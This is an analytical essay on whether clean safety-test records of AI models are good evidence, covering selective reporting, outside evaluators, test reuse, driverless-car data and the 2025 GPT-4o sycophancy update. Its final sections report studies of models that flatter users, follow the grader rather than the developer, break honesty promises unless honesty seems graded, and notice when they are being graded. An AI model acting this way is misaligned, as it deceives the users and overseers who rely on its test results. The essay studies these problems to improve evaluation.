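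Rubin also argues that hidden tests of one hypothesis don't weaken a claim about another. On that reasoning, an unreported failure on a cybersecurity suite doesn't weaken a developer's claim that its model passed a biological weapons suite. But it does weaken a claim that the model is robust, because that claim covers both suites. Popper's reliance on rivals also works poorly for AI companies, since outsiders can't retest a model that the developer hasn't released or repeat tests that it keeps private.

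Rubin's other objection concerns Mayo's version of severity, which depends on how often a test procedure would go wrong if researchers repeated it many times. Researchers who preregister often change their plans for good reasons, such as switching statistical tests when the data break an assumption of the original one. Across five fields, about three-quarters of preregistered studies departed from their plans in some way. Different data would have prompted other changes, so nobody can count all the tests the procedure might have involved or calculate its error rate. Lakens replies that readers can assess a change by checking whether other reasonable analyses give the same answer. Rubin answers that this still ignores the changes different data would have prompted.

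Rubin accepts that preregistration helps when researchers can fix the whole procedure and keep to it, as in factory quality control. An automated safety benchmark comes close to this, because a developer can fix the requests, the grader and the pass mark, then run everything without further decisions. Red-teamers have to respond to what the model does, so they can't write down their attacks in advance. The developer can still commit beforehand to who will attack the model and for how long, and promise to publish the outcome.

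Even an imperfect plan would solve much of the problem in the ten-suite example, because readers would know that the developer had planned ten suites and published five, and could ask about the others. Rubin's point about error rates doesn't change that.

### Who now chooses and publishes

Until recently, developers controlled most of what outsiders could publish about unreleased models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI stated that outside testers needed its approval to publish pre-release red-teaming results, and that it made the final decision on what went into system cards. Testers could publish freely about a model once it was public. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own internal safety tests on each other's released models, so each company's models underwent tests chosen by a competitor.

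Outside evaluators gained more access in 2026. Anthropic showed METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers both the evidence and what Anthropic removed from the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the start that, except where noted, no withheld information was important to its conclusions. Readers then know that someone outside the companies has seen the withheld information and judged whether it matters.

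On 15 October, Anthropic announced broader terms for METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the two sides agreed in advance which categories of information could be redacted.

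Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish. Reuters also reports that experts are concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may hesitate to publish a damning report, even if its contract allows it.

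OpenAI reached agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will look for what is missing from some of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's task bears most directly on the choice of tests, because readers can't tell from a developer's list of passed tests which ones the developer never thought to run.

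Apollo has published its terms, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, which will include the questions they couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

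The rule about unfavourable findings matters more than how much OpenAI may withhold. Redactions that don't depend on the result make a report less informative, but they don't bias it towards good news. However, the same information can be both a trade secret and an unfavourable finding, and readers then have to rely on Apollo's account of how the redactions affected its conclusions.

OpenAI also helps decide what Apollo examines. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. Agreeing on the claims beforehand stops either side from choosing them after seeing the results. But OpenAI knows its own weaknesses better than Apollo does and could keep them out of the agreement.

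In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, criticises the assessments' narrow scopes and notes that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. Von Arx says that talking to employees helps evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such assessments yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Thezvi welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

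### What a developer would have to disclose

A developer could remove the doubt about selection by publishing a dated list of every test suite and red-teaming exercise before testing starts. For each one, it would name the source of the requests, the number of attempts per request, the grader and the pass mark. Afterwards, it would publish a result for every entry, including any it abandoned, and label any tests it had added. OpenAI says that the most useful evaluation reports specify which claim the setup was designed to test.

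The list would also have to include the graders. Wan and colleagues suggest reporting comparisons made with more than one grader, and Chouldechova and colleagues want a grader's accuracy reported separately for each model. A developer that tried four graders should report all four results.

Some test requests have to stay secret, because attackers could learn from them or developers could train on them. The developer could still publish the name and size of each test suite and a digital fingerprint of its file, so that an evaluator could later confirm the file hadn't been changed.

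Readers would still have to trust that the list was complete. An outside evaluator with access like METR's at Anthropic could search the developer's internal records for tests missing from the list. It could then publish a short statement, like METR's on redactions, on whether any unreported result would have changed its conclusions. In the example, a reader who knew that the developer had named ten suites and the model had passed them all could use the ratio of 0.0016 instead of 0.62. The records would also have to show how many versions of the model the developer tested, since it can hide failures just as well by releasing only the best-scoring version.

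## What reusing the same tests does to the evidence

A developer can publish every result and still have a misleading record if it uses the same tests too often. Good tests take a lot of work to write, so developers run them on one version of a model after another. Test items can leak into the training data, developers can choose among versions by test score, and they can fix each failure and then retest on the same items.

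### Leaked test items

A model trained on a test request and a suitable response to it may pass that test and still mishandle similar requests. Suppose 400 of a benchmark's 500 requests have leaked into a model's training data, and the model passes all 500. Only the other 100 passes are evidence about how it handles new requests, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3%, rather than the 0.6% that 500 such passes would give. Someone who doesn't know which requests leaked can't make this correction.

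Keeping test scores secret doesn't solve the problem, because the model has already seen the test items. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) suggests testing on data collected after the model's training ended.

### The best of a hundred versions

Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model, each of which fails on 2% of requests independently of the others, and tests them all on the same 500 requests. Each version should fail about ten times, but some will fail less often by chance. The best of the 100 has a 63% chance of failing three times or fewer, compared with 1% for a version picked beforehand.

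If the developer releases the winner and reports three failures in 500 tests, its failure rate appears to be 0.6%. The usual formula gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.5%, which is below the true rate. This can happen even if the developer reports the score honestly, because the winner was selected partly for its good luck on those same tests.

A reader who knows there were 100 versions can correct for this by allowing each version's bound a 0.05% chance of being wrong instead of 5%, which raises the upper bound to about 2.8%. The increase is fairly small, but readers can make this correction only if the developer publishes the number of versions it tried.

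Real versions differ, so choosing by test score also helps developers find better ones. If half the versions fail on 1% of requests and half on 3%, the version with the best score will almost certainly come from the better half. It will most often show one failure, and 28% of the time it will show none. The developer will then have chosen well, but the score will understate the version's 1% failure rate. Versions of one model also tend to fail on the same requests, so their scores differ less by luck than in this example.

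### Repairing failures and testing again

Suppose a model fails on ten of 500 requests. The developer trains it to handle those ten and repeats the test, and the model passes all 500. It would do so even if the training had taught it to handle only those ten requests and left its real failure rate at about 2%.

The original failures are more informative. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good found a way to estimate how much a random sample has missed, by counting the things that turned up in it exactly once. For a safety test, the share of requests that would expose a weakness nobody has seen yet is roughly

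weaknesses that appeared exactly once / number of tests.

If the ten failures came from ten different weaknesses, the estimate is 10/500, or 2%. Even perfect repairs would then barely lower the failure rate, because the model probably has many other weaknesses like them. If seven failures came from one weakness and the other three each came from a different one, the estimate is 3/500, or 0.6%, and the repairs have removed most of the problem. The estimate assumes that repairs create no new faults, and someone has to judge which failures share a cause. Even so, it would be more useful to a reader than the perfect score after the repairs.

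### When each test depends on the last

Repairing a model after each test is an example of adaptive reuse, in which earlier results shape what the developer tests next. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues treat each evaluation as a question about an average, such as how often a version fails, and work out how many test items it takes to answer every question accurately.

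If the developer fixes all its questions in advance, the number of test items it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. The chance that a score on n items is wrong by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). With m questions, the chance that at least one answer is that far off is at most m times this bound. Getting every answer right to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,000 items for one question, 41,000 for 100 questions and 64,000 for 10,000.

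If the developer receives exact scores and can use them to choose its next question, the number of items may have to grow in proportion to the number of questions. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that shows why. An attacker who knows nothing about 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels submits random guesses. About half of the submissions score slightly above 50% by luck. The attacker keeps those and takes a majority vote among them for each label. The vote should get about 61% of the labels right with 1,000 submissions and about 71% with 4,000, but it would get only 50% right on new data.

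The evaluator can reduce the harm from reusing a test by adding a little random noise to each score. The number of items then needs to grow only with roughly the square root of the number of questions. A much slower method brings the growth back down to nearly logarithmic, but its running time rises exponentially with the number of attributes in each data item.

Noise helps because it can make the scores differentially private, which means that replacing any one test item hardly changes the probability of any reported score. The developer can then learn how well a version does overall but very little about particular items, so it can't easily fit the next version to them.

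| How the developer asks its questions | Items needed for 100 times as many questions |
|---|---|
| All fixed in advance | about 1.6 times as many (going from 100 to 10,000) |
| Each may depend on earlier exact scores | up to 100 times as many |
| Each may depend on earlier blurred scores | roughly 10 times as many, ignoring logarithmic factors |

The number of times the developer reacts to results can matter more than the number of questions. Dwork and colleagues give another method, which needs an amount of data that grows with the number of rounds of testing multiplied by the logarithm of the number of questions. A developer that runs 1,000 tests, revises its model and runs 1,000 more has completed only two rounds.

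### A leaderboard that reports only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt designed a simpler safeguard, the Ladder, for machine-learning competitions, in which teams submit entries repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder compares each entry with the team's best so far and, if the new one is better by a set margin, publishes its rounded score. Otherwise, it repeats the old best score.

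This works because clear improvements are rare. With a margin of one percentage point and a starting error rate of 10%, the Ladder can report at most ten improvements, however many entries a team submits. Between improvements, the team learns only that its latest entry wasn't clearly better, so it can't combine small lucky gains the way the attacker with the random guesses did.

With k entries and n test items, the Ladder's worst error is on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), while an ordinary leaderboard's can be on the order of √(k/n). Going from 100 entries to 10,000 could make an ordinary leaderboard's error ten times larger but would increase the Ladder's much less. When Blum and Hardt reran a real photo-rating competition with 1,785 valid entries from 200 teams, a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically produced nearly the same rankings as the original leaderboard.

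The guarantee weakens if one competitor uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An AI company has a similar problem if ten of its teams each test against the same suite and share what they learn.

Blum and Hardt suggest that the Ladder may also explain why reusing a test often does little harm even without a safeguard. A researcher who uses a test score only to see whether a new model clearly beats the old one acts as if the Ladder were in place.

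### Benchmarks that survived years of reuse

Researchers had used two collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether models did as well on new images (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They followed the original procedures as closely as they could to build new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Every model did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

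A drop like this could have three causes: chance, developers fitting their models to the old test, or a difference between the old and new images. The samples were too large for chance to explain it. Later models lost the least accuracy, and the models' ranking hardly changed. If fitting to the old test had caused the drop, later models should have lost the most, because researchers had tuned them over more rounds. On CIFAR-10, each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only the easiest of their candidate images.

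*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, which means fitting a model to the quirks of particular data. It compared the public rankings, which competitors could consult throughout, with final rankings on data that the organisers had used only once. Dwork and colleagues had previously cited Kaggle competitions as clear evidence that reuse leads to overfitting.

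### Newer experiments

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) compares two ways of choosing training settings, using 36,000 models trained on five image and language tasks. One uses the score on a separate validation set, and the other uses the score on the test set itself, which textbooks forbid. Each choice was among 30 random settings. Choosing on the test set raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.08 to 0.18 points, depending on the type of model. On a small language task, the gain was 1.0 to 1.6 points. The rankings stayed the same, apart from swaps between neighbours too close to separate.

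One reason is that the same setting often won both times, as it did in about 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs. Luck has little influence on the choice when one option is clearly better, but it decides everything in my example of 100 equally good versions. Fregonara and colleagues also point out that random search doesn't learn from earlier scores, so a developer who does might overfit more.

Bertran and colleagues studied AI agents that learn from earlier scores. Agents running on Claude Opus developed models for eight tasks, making up to several hundred attempts per task, and the scores they saw stayed close to their scores on hidden data. Another agent then summarised each successful strategy in at most 32 tokens, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from that summary and the training data. The fresh agent came within 5% of the original result for 38 of 41 strategies. A summary that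 short can't contain much information about particular test items. The original agents also did as well or slightly better when they learned only whether each attempt had beaten the best so far, rather than its score.

Bertran and colleagues then let agents see the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on hidden data. These gains disappeared when a fresh agent worked from a short summary, even one of 128 tokens. When the researchers treated failure to reproduce the score as a warning sign, they caught all 38 cases and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

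In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied systems that repeatedly modify themselves and keep changes that improve a test score. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies forest cover, and the system used the same test set to choose which to keep. With 2,000 test items, 75 of the changes accepted across 30 runs by a rule that always kept the best-scoring change brought no improvement on hidden data. That was nearly one in five of the changes it accepted, and the share for the worst rule was 20.7%.

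Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, requires stronger evidence in later rounds and reports to the system only which change it has accepted. It accepted no false improvements and ended with almost the same total gain, 7.02 percentage points compared with 7.04 for the best-scoring rule. The simple rule overstated its total gain by only about 0.4 points, so a final score can be nearly accurate even after many bad decisions.

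*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) gives the least reassuring result. The Ladder's protection depends on there being a single best score to beat. If developers can rank models by any weighting of several criteria, many more entries can count as a new best, and each new best reveals something about the test. When the number of criteria is fixed, the amount of test data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of entries. But once the number of criteria reaches the order of that logarithm, the amount needed grows with the square root of the number of entries.

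Allouah and Duchi tried this on four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. Their attacker submitted thousands of random rules for sending each prompt to one of two models, then combined the rules that had scored well. The final entry falsely came first in 95% of trials, on average, when the attacker could see the score on each criterion for every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on all of them. This fell to 49% when the attacker could see only a single overall score, and only for entries that set a new record. An attack can't show how often ordinary development produces a false winner, and Allouah and Duchi leave that question open.

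### From rankings to rare failures

Most of the reassuring studies measure accuracy, and many focus on whether models keep the same ranking on a new test. But a safety claim usually depends on the failure rate itself, and Recht and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results look much less reassuring when expressed as error rates.

| Model | Errors on the old test | Errors on the new test | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
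| Best model tested | 1.6% | 4.5% | 2.8 times |
| Wide ResNet | 4.1% | 10.3% | 2.5 times |
| ResNet-110 | 6.5% | 14.8% | 2.3 times |
| Early neural network | 11.5% | 22.5% | 2.0 times |
| Random features | 14.4% | 26.9% | 1.9 times |

The models' ranking stayed the same, but the best model's error rate nearly tripled. Harder images, rather than test reuse, probably caused the increase. Either way, a developer could be right that its new model is safer than its old one and still report a failure rate several times too low.

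Small errors also matter more when failures are rare. Overstating a model's score by 0.1 percentage points makes almost no difference if its accuracy is 95%, but it would make a true failure rate of 0.15% look like 0.05%. Blum and Hardt's self-adjusting Ladder relies on an approximation that works only if error rates aren't too close to zero, but developers want safety failure rates to be close to zero.

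Safety work also differs from ordinary tuning because developers read the failed responses, work out what went wrong and train against it. This is closer to Bertran and colleagues' second experiment, where agents could see the examples, than to their first, where agents saw only scores. Safety tests also produce many separate results. Anthropic's basic test of harmful requests, for example, has 112 combinations of policy area and language that a team could track separately. Allouah and Duchi's result is less worrying if the team compares models on one combination at a time than if it compares them on all the combinations together, using weights that change.

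For some safety work, results on reused tests should still be good evidence. If a developer can describe its repair in a sentence that mentions none of the failed requests, and a second team can get the same improvement from that sentence, the repair is probably general. Nobody seems to have tried Bertran and colleagues' reproduction test on safety training. It would take little effort and would show whether a record of passed tests comes from a general repair or from many small patches.

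### Whether repaired failures can support a claim of robustness

Philosophers have long disputed whether data used to build a theory can also support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person predicts the same 100 results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust only the second person about the last toss, although both now make the same claims about all 100 tosses.

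Data used to arrive at a claim can still support it. Mayo gives the example of a teacher who calculates a class's average exam score from the students' scores, which are excellent evidence for that average. Her example counters the view, held by some philosophers, that a theory gets no support from the facts its author built it to fit because those facts had no chance of refuting it. Similarly, ten failures in 500 tests are good evidence that a model's failure rate is around 2%. But if the developer then changes the model to remove those ten failures, passing the same tests is weaker evidence of robustness than passing new ones would be.

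The philosopher John Worrall draws a more useful distinction by calling evidence "use-novel" if nobody used it to build the theory. In his example, the wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light, so physicists measure it from a pattern of light and dark bands. If light is a wave, the pattern supports that wavelength, but it doesn't support the wave theory itself. A result that follows from the theory without any such adjustment does support it. For Worrall, evidence the scientist already knew about can still support the theory if building the theory didn't require it.

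For an AI model, the equivalent of the wave theory might be the claim that a developer's safety training prepares a model for requests it has never seen. If the developer uses ten failed requests to decide what to add to the training, and the model then handles those ten, this suggests that the additions were suitable, provided the training method works in general. It gives little reason to believe that the method works in general. There would be more reason to believe that if the model also handled requests that the developer had not used to change the training.

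Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the problem to overfitting instead. Data always contain some noise, and a scientist who fits the data too closely ends up with a theory that predicts badly. They compare Penny, who builds a theory from part of the data and predicts the rest, with Annie, who builds hers from all of it. If we can measure how well each theory balances simplicity against fit, it doesn't matter that Penny predicted some of the data and Annie didn't. Otherwise, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit.

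This seems the better account for repaired failures, because it explains why some repairs are harmless to the evidence. Suppose an AI agent deletes another team's file during a test and the developer removes its permission to delete files. Outsiders can see that the repair is general, so it doesn't matter that a test failure prompted it. But when a developer retrains the model, nobody can easily tell from the new weights whether the repair is general. Outsiders are then like someone who can't inspect Annie's theory, and they need new tests.

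Readers also need to know which passes came after a repair. *State of the field*, a review of the philosophical debate, considers a scientist who pretends to have predicted data she had already collected. It quotes the view that such a lie would be akin to fabricating results. A developer that presents a repaired failure as an ordinary pass misleads its readers in the same way.

Finnur Dellsén argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (2025) that building a theory around known data can also have an advantage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, he argues that such data are less likely to be fabricated, since a scientist hoping to confirm a prediction has a motive to manipulate the results. Likewise, a developer that publishes failures and then fixes them gives readers some reason to trust its reporting, even though passing the tests after the fix is weak evidence of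 robustness.

### What a fresh test set would show

Testing on fresh requests from the same source, which neither the model nor its developer has seen, would remove most of these doubts. The winner among the 100 equal versions would fail about ten of 500 fresh requests, instead of three. If the developer's repair had taught the model only ten particular requests and left its failure rate at 2%, its chance of passing all 500 would be about 1 in 24,000. If the repair had lowered the rate to 0.1%, the chance would be 61%. Passing all 500 fresh requests as well would therefore be very strong evidence that the repair was general.

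A worse score on the fresh set doesn't prove that the developer overfitted, because the new requests may be harder, as the new images were for Recht and colleagues. Testers can check this by running both sets on a comparison model whose developer never used the old set. If that model fails equally often on both, the sets are probably about equally hard, and reuse is the likely reason for the other model's worse score. The comparison needs many requests. A rise from three failures in 500 to ten in 500 is only borderline evidence of a change, although the ten failures are a fair estimate of the current failure rate.

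A new test set also stops being new once the developer starts responding to its results. Suppose an outside evaluator holds 5,000 secret requests and the developer wants to test 50 versions. The evaluator could avoid reuse by testing each version on a different 100 requests, but passing all 100 would show only that a version's failure rate is below about 3%.

Alternatively, the evaluator could run every version on all 5,000 requests and tell the developer only whether it beat the best so far. If there are seven improvements, counting the first version, the developer could have received any of about 14 million sequences of answers. The upper bound on the failure rate grows only with the logarithm of this number, so if the seventh improvement had no failures, its 95% bound would be about 0.4%. This is more than six times the 0.06% from using the 5,000 requests once, but far below 3%.

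If the tests were secret, the developer would not see the failures, and it needs to see them to repair the model. It could keep using its old tests to find and repair faults, and use the secret ones only to measure the result.

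## Whether clean records have predicted behaviour in use

Fresh tests show how a model handles new test requests, but developers cite passing records as evidence of how it will behave in real use. One way to check that evidence is to look at how systems with good records later behaved in use. Driverless cars provide some of the best data, because serious crashes are hard to miss and one company publishes how far its cars have driven.

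### The first 271 million miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To be 95% confident that driverless cars were no worse, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Google's test fleet had covered 1.3 million miles in six years, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before release.

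Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is nearly the distance Kalra and Paddock asked for, but it doesn't settle the question about deaths.

Their figure assumes no deaths. Waymo counts crashes that cause death or serious injury as one category, and its published totals imply about three of them. If none of the three killed anyone, the 95% upper bound is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the 2013 rate. One death would raise the bound to 1.75, and three would raise it to 2.86. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. At its spring 2026 pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need more than 40 years to reach 8.8 billion miles.

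The national death rate is also a poor comparison, because it includes motorways, lorries and motorcycles, while Waymo's figures cover only ordinary streets in five urban areas.

### Crashes that injure people

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a claim about them needs far fewer miles to support it. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages, and the intervals assume that the human rate is known exactly.

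| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. The remaining doubt is about the comparison, because Waymo built it and had to estimate how many injury crashes human drivers never report.

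An independent study reached a similar result for injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

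The crash rate depended on what the researchers counted as a crash. Companies had reported 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, but the researchers judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of them. Counting every reported crash would make the rate more than four times as high, much as a strict grader can make a chatbot look worse than a lenient one does. The researchers could calculate rates only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their mileage.

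According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some critics also argue that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average car on the road mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on road safety as it is now, and the average driver is the right comparison for that. A claim that its cars drive better than a sober, attentive person in a new car would need a comparison with drivers like that.

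The safety researcher Phil Koopman adds that overall figures can distract from unusual failures. Airbags are an older example, since they saved many lives overall but early designs were dangerous for some occupants. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, cite estimates that frontal airbags had saved about 50,000 American lives by 2017, and that airbag deployments had killed 320 people by 2009.

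### Whether early miles predicted later ones

In their first 71.1 million miles, Waymo's cars were in 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed, or 0.48 per million miles, according to an earlier count by the company. At that rate, they would have had about 96 more in the next 200 million miles, but they had about 46. The early record correctly predicted the most important result, that the cars would keep crashing much less often than people, but it overestimated the number of crashes by a factor of two. This comparison assumes that Waymo counted crashes the same way both times.

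The forecast could easily have been wrong in the other direction. Scanlon and Kusano's team, who work at Waymo, describe a study of a driverless service in San Francisco whose cars first drove in areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After the commercial launch, the cars drove more in busy areas, and the expected human crash rate on their routes rose to more than 30% above that average. Anyone who had projected the early crash rate forward without allowing for the change in routes would have been too optimistic.

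The software also changed. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, treat the failure rates before and after a major update as two separate unknowns. Miles driven before the update then count as evidence about the new version only as far as the assessor can justify a link between the two rates. They also warn against basing safety decisions on the trend in disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the car. That trend can help a company plan its testing, but fewer disengagements don't by themselves show that the car has become safer.

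These results are encouraging for people who treat passed tests as evidence of robustness. However, they come from driving, where the task changes little from day to day, failures cause visible damage or injuries, and few people try to make the cars crash.

### What a record has to say about each failure

Crash records also need to describe the failures in enough detail. Salako and Muhammad showed how much this detail can matter in their August 2026 study of a safety monitor that can brake needlessly or miss a danger.

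In their example, an assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor fails no more than about once in 9 billion decisions. While the record is clean, it makes no difference whether the logs can distinguish the two kinds of failure. Then the monitor fails once, after about 900 billion correct decisions. To regain the earlier confidence, the assessor needs about 10 billion more correct decisions if the kind of failure is unknown, but about 10 trillion if it is known.

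The extra detail makes the assessor more cautious because good monitors might almost never make one of the two mistakes. If that mistake is missing a danger, a single miss is strong evidence that a monitor isn't good. An assessor who can't rule out that good monitors *never* miss a danger will not regain confidence after a miss, however many correct decisions follow.

Even detailed logs don't always show whether a decision was right. If the monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, the braking may have been unnecessary, so someone has to work out what would have happened without it. Similarly, when a filter blocks a chatbot's answer, the log records the block but not whether the answer would have helped anyone do harm.

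### A model update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. About 500 million people were then using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI explained afterwards that the update had generally looked good in offline evaluations, which don't involve real users, and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried it. But none of the tests used to approve the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time, though their hands-on testing didn't explicitly cover it. Some expert testers did say that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. In a blog post published the same week, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) said he thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and A/B tests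 over those impressions.

Winning the A/B tests may even have been evidence that the update was sycophantic. People often like being agreed with, so a sycophantic update may be more likely to win than an honest one. If 90% of sycophantic updates win their A/B tests and 60% of other updates do, a win has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and should raise a 10% suspicion of sycophancy to about 14%.

OpenAI thinks that training the model on user feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable responses, probably made the problem worse. If a developer trains a model to win users' approval and then tests whether users approve of it, the test is unlikely to reveal that the model has become too eager to please.

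In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, add more safeguards for honesty, widen its evaluations and give users more chances to test models before release. Measuring sycophancy directly should help to catch the same fault again, but it won't necessarily reveal faults that nobody has thought to measure.

The update's behaviour in use did not contradict the results of any test it had passed. The case shows that good results on many tests are weak evidence about a behaviour that none of them measured. It can't show how often clean records mislead people, because people remember this update for its failure. Critics of scientific realism have the same problem when they argue from a list of famous abandoned theories.

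Determined attackers have broken many published defences that did well in their designers' own tests.

### Training that favours the grader

Adding a test for every known fault works less well if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being graded. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader often provides the rewards. A model might learn to do what its developer wants, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

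In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell whether a model follows the grader or the developer. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. The first copy's documents said that the grader preferred one thing and the developer preferred the opposite. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If the copies' behaviour then differed in line with the grader's supposed preferences, the model was following the grader.

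The researchers first checked the method on three versions of an open model. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please ordinary users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

They then applied it to checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest but could finish only by breaking that promise.

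| | Broke its promise after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task | After reading that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% was close to the later checkpoint's rate before it saw any of the documents. If a test made it obvious that honesty would score well, an evaluator might therefore see a broken promise in fewer than one run in ten, even though the model would otherwise break its promise in most runs.

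The same trend appeared in harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers. Their choices between users, developers and an invented European law changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone. In a separate experiment, training an open model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

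These results don't show that o3 behaved this way after release, because OpenAI gives its products safety training and these checkpoints had none. The tests also mainly covered programming, where graders are especially prominent. The study does show that training can make a model follow its grader more closely as an unintended side effect.

### How often models think about being graded

Newer models also show signs of thinking about graders, according to evidence from several developers that Højmark's team reviewed. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Anthropic's monitors found signs inside Claude Opus 4.8 that it was aware of a grader, even though the prompt didn't mention one and the model hadn't written about one. Developers often count only the times a model voices suspicion, which misses some cases.

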